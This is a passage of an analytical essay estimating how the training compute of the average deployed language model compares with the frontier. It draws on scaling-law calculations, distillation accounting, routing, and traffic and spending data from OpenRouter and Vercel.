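T = 3D × [(0.3478 × second term) ÷ (0.3658 × third term) − 1]

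All the models below have the same predicted loss as Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Cheapest overall for about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.1 trillion served tokens |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 2 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 9 trillion |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 41 trillion |
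| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 trillion |

Heavy use favors a smaller model trained with more compute. A 20-billion-parameter model needs more than three times as much training compute as Chinchilla to reach the same quality. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach that quality with any amount of text.

Popular models reach these volumes quickly. In early December 2026, the most used model in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, or 2.5 trillion about every five and a half hours. Much of this text is probably cached and needs little new computation, but even if nine tenths of it needed none, the smaller model would break even in just over two days.

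The exact numbers are less certain than the direction. The coefficient 2085.43 has a standard error of about 1,293, and DeepMind's formula describes models with an older design and older data. It also tends to exaggerate the value of extra text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, using from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the longest runs, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to shorter runs predicted. With the coefficients from all their runs, the 35-billion-parameter model would need roughly 6 trillion tokens. It would take about twice as much training compute as the larger model and pay off after about 10 trillion served tokens. (Those coefficients are rounded to two decimal places and come from a different dataset, so this comparison is rough.)

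*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that scaling laws extrapolate well only if the training runs used to fit them cover a wide range of tokens-per-parameter ratios. In tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), DeepMind's scaling law mostly extrapolates worse than a newer one.

Developers have nevertheless moved far in the direction the calculation suggests. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, more than eight times the best ratio for training alone.

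The case for small models gets stronger if the software can try a problem several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave every model the same budget for answering, so that a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten attempts for each one by a 70-billion-parameter model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

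1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A small model that solves a problem 20% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. Roberts and colleagues fitted this kind of relationship to 106 versions of small models and found that the best model was much smaller and trained for much longer than DeepMind's formula recommends. But all of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a customer only if something, such as a test for computer code, can pick out the right one.

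None of this explains why a typical deployed model should have less training compute than the frontier. At equal quality, heavy use is a reason to use more training compute. A developer can also train a smaller model with the same compute and accept slightly lower quality. A model with 35 billion parameters trained on 2.8 trillion tokens takes the same training compute as Chinchilla, and its predicted loss is only slightly higher, at 1.979 instead of 1.974. The gap in training compute must come mainly from customers accepting lower quality for a lower price, and from developers finding ways to reach the same quality with less training compute.

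### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation is one of the cheaper ways to make a small model more capable. A large model, the teacher, writes answers to many prompts, and the developer trains a smaller student model on them. The student learns from worked solutions that would have been expensive to collect or to discover through its own reinforcement learning.

Suppose a teacher has 800 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It writes a trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion active parameters, which trains on 10 trillion tokens in total. The student's training compute could be any of three figures:

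| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Also writing the teacher's answers | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Also training the teacher | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The narrowest count covers only the final training run, which is what "training compute" usually means. It is the right count for predicting how many chips the run occupied. A budget can reasonably include the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, since the developer would not have generated them otherwise. The count could also include the teacher's training, because nobody could reproduce the student from scratch without it. But the teacher may also serve customers and train several other students, so adding all of its training compute to each student's total counts the same compute many times.

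Whether a student model's training compute includes its teacher's can affect the average more than anything else. Suppose the four middle models in the invented catalogue are students of the largest one. Adding the teacher's full training compute to each student's total raises the mean per token from 8 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and makes the average model look close to the frontier. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among all five models avoids the double counting and gives a mean of 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

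Outsiders can rarely make this adjustment for real models, because developers seldom disclose which models had a teacher or how much training data the teacher generated. The teacher and student may also belong to different companies. If Anthropic is right that MiniMax trained on its conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chips generated some of MiniMax's training data.

### Cheap versions and routing

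Developers usually sell several models at once, because few tasks need the best one. If a developer trains each model on the same number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with 500 times less compute then has about 22 times fewer parameters and uses about 22 times less arithmetic per token. The smaller model may do just as well at sorting emails or extracting dates from invoices.

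OpenRouter's rankings show that in some model families, the lighter model gets more use. In one week in early December, the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM 5.3 processed 3.7 trillion tokens, while its lighter version, Flash, processed 12.6 trillion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was in the top ten, but no version of GPT-6 Astra was. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, sent about three times as many tokens to Claude Opus 5.5 as to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on the last day of data, although Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, was not in the top ten either.

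Customers can also divide one job among several models. The *AI Gateway Production Index* from the web-hosting company Vercel covers seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams that use Vercel's broker. On average, the applications with the most traffic spread their requests over more than 30 models.

Routing can also be automatic. A small program, often a model itself, judges how hard each request is and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so a router that sent four out of five equally long requests to Sol would reduce the bill by 64%:

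0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT began routing questions to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Users may not know which one answered, so even a perfect survey of them would not show how traffic is split between the models. OpenAI could publish the split, but there appears to be no public figure.

Flagship models are not always the largest. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and very large models were expensive to serve at the time because chip memory was limited. Andrew Lohn described such choices to the publication Transformer as a trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference.

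### Older models

Older models account for less of the gap than one might expect, at least among customers who use a broker. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about 5% is left after half a year.

Frontier training compute grows 4–5× a year, or roughly 30% every two months. A two-month delay in deployment therefore can't explain a tenfold gap in training compute between the model that produces the average token and the frontier model.

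A model can lose most of its share without losing many customers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by the last week of the month K3 had 82% of all Kimi tokens on Vercel's service. Nearly all of K3's traffic was new, and the older Kimi models' traffic fell only slightly, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*.

These figures probably understate how much older models are used elsewhere. Switching models through a broker may only require changing a name in the software, whereas a bank that has tested a product on one model may keep using it until the developer withdraws it. Developers can also release several versions built on the same pre-training run, so a model with a new name may not have a new base model.

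### Open-weight and specialised models

On OpenRouter, open-weight models are the main reason the average deployed model has moved away from the largest training runs. Their share of the platform's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

Open-weight models can compete because they are cheap and not far behind in ability. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

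Some of these models clearly took far less compute to train than the largest models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, ninth in the weekly ranking, has 55 billion active parameters. Even if Nvidia had trained it on 50 trillion tokens, a generous assumption, pre-training would have taken 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Counting by tokens leaves out many deployed models, including those for images, speech, biology and robotics. It also leaves out the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram, which are now large transformers but produce rankings instead of text sold by the token. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that Meta divided its AI chips roughly equally between recommendation and frontier AI in mid-2025. The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an average weighted by inference compute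 could differ a lot from one weighted by tokens. Companies rarely publish the training compute of recommendation models, so outsiders cannot tell which average would be higher.

### What pulls the average up

Renting makes very large models available to customers who could never train one. A company with $1 million to spend could rent an H100 at $2 an hour for 500,000 hours. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, it could perform

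(5 × 10⁵ hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

The estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, about 700 times higher. The same company can use a model of that class through an API for a few cents a request. The developer can spread the training cost over all its customers, which comes to $490 each for a million customers.

Without renting, many customers would use a small model on their own machines, or none. The average deployed model is below the frontier, but renting lets the average customer use a model trained with far more compute than they could afford alone. Renting makes the most difference for small companies and individuals. A large company could host an open-weight model itself, so renting may change only who owns the chips.

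Customers also pay a lot more for better models when mistakes are expensive. A programming error can take an engineer hours to find, which costs far more than the few dollars saved on tokens. Epoch AI attributed the very fast growth in demand for frontier models in early 2026 mainly to coding and other agentic work. On Vercel's service, Anthropic received 61% of the spending for 32% of the tokens in June 2026, according to the July 2026 edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*.

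Agents do not always favour the top models. In early January 2026, agents on OpenRouter paid more per million tokens than people did, $1.00 against $0.82. By the week of 9 November, agents paid $0.12 and people paid $0.41. Part of the fall in the agents' price comes from caching, because agents reread the same text many times and a cached input token costs about an eighth as much as an uncached one. But many agents also moved to open-weight models over the same period. It becomes hard to justify using the best model for every step of a long task once a cheap one can complete most of them.

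### Which models get the traffic?

The most detailed public data come from brokers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the broker OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. The data included each request's model, length and timing, but not its text. Closed models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens, open-weight models from outside China 13.7% and Chinese open-weight models 13.0%. The share of Chinese open-weight models started close to 1% and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

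OpenRouter's new study covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026, 25 times as many tokens as the year before. Vercel's figures, which come from a different group of customers, show a similar shift. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives Vercel's numbers for August.

| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
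|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | not given |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | not given |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter | week of 9 November 2026 | 73% | just over a quarter |

In August, Vercel's customers paid about eight times as much per token on average for closed models as for open-weight models. Because of this price gap, open-weight models led in tokens used but closed models led in spending.

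Traffic is also concentrated. Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 91 trillion tokens in the first week of December, 62% of the total for OpenRouter's ten most used models. Claude Opus 5.5 had 7%. The ranking changes quickly. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, for example, lost 65% of its traffic in one week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counts six Chinese models among the top nine in the week to 22 November, the 30th consecutive week that Chinese models led. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time in 2026.

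Price roughly indicates how much traffic goes to the top of the market. For *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) collected about six weeks of OpenRouter data from August and September 2026. About 80% of tokens went to models that charged less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models that charged $5 or more. Sorting the same traffic by output-token price changes these shares to 57% and 10.5%.

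Selland also describes how such data can mislead. One developer cut a model's price from $5 to $2, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week into a cheaper category. This made traffic to expensive models appear to fall by 1.53 trillion tokens a week, or a third, while the market grew by two thirds. If that model still counts as expensive, the traffic rises by 2%. Several other expensive models appeared to lose all their customers because they had dropped out of the 50 models that OpenRouter lists separately. Their successors had almost exactly the same traffic.

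Another way to compare deployed models with the frontier is to rank them by ability. *Model Release Exhaustion*, an investor's blog post, matches OpenRouter's most used models with their scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 82–85% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one. In one week in August, the token-weighted average score was about 23% below the best. Differences in ability are a poor measure of differences in compute, since a newer model can match an older one with much less training.

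### How representative are the brokers?

OpenRouter is no longer small. It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or about 25 billion a minute. That is more than three quarters of the traffic Google reported for direct use of its API in the third quarter.

Spending through OpenRouter remains tiny. The prices that agents and people paid in the week of 9 November imply total spending of roughly $33 million on 182 trillion tokens, assuming that accounts with mixed use paid about as much as people did. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged $1.3 billion a week, about 40 times as much. Companies that spend heavily on top models evidently buy most of their access directly or through a cloud company, so OpenRouter's data probably understate the share of expensive models in the market.

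People who use a broker are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes models easy to compare and replace, and many of them care about price. Some of the traffic is free, including all of Nemotron's on the weekly list. A few large customers or a temporary discount could move a model up or down the ranking. OpenRouter says that it "isn't the whole market". It also has a commercial interest in showing that customers want many models from one place. So does the payments company Stripe, which bought OpenRouter in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026).

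Broker data is also biased in the other direction, because it undercounts small models. The 2025 study found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* disputes this reading, noting that such models are designed to run efficiently. A company can run one on its own computers, and a phone can run the smallest, without sending requests through a broker.

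Surveys of business users can reach companies that buy directly, but they usually count companies, not tokens. A firm that uses Claude for its programmers and an open-weight model for millions of customer emails may name Claude as its main model, even though most of its tokens come from the open-weight model. Investors and vendors who run such surveys may also have a stake in the result.

Download counts of open-weight models are even harder to interpret. They are some evidence of developers' interest but almost none of how much the models are used. A host may download a model once and serve it to a million people through an API, while a testing system may download it every night and hardly use it.

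### Why nobody has measured the average

Calculating the average training compute of deployed models, weighted by tokens, requires each model's traffic and training compute. OpenRouter publishes the traffic for its own service, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish theirs by model. No public estimates appear to exist for the training compute of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna or the other closed models that get much of the spending. Even for open-weight models, estimating training compute requires the number of training tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning as well as the number of parameters.

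A simple formula shows what would have to be true for the average to be close to the frontier or far from it. If models at the frontier serve a share s of the tokens, and the rest took on average a fraction r of the frontier's training compute, then

mean per token ÷ frontier = s + (1 − s) × r

The mean can never be lower than s times the frontier. Taking Selland's two figures for expensive models as a very rough stand-in for s, and guessing that the other models took between 1% and 20% of the frontier's compute, gives

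0.033 + 0.967 × 0.01 ≈ 4%

0.105 + 0.895 × 0.2 ≈ 28%

On these assumptions, the average token on OpenRouter would come from a model trained with between a twenty-fifth and just over a quarter of the compute of the largest models. Both ends are estimates, because a high price does not prove that a model took a lot of compute to train, and the range of 1–20% is a guess. The average for the whole market could be higher, because large companies buy top models directly, or lower, because search summaries and free chatbots probably rely on small ones.
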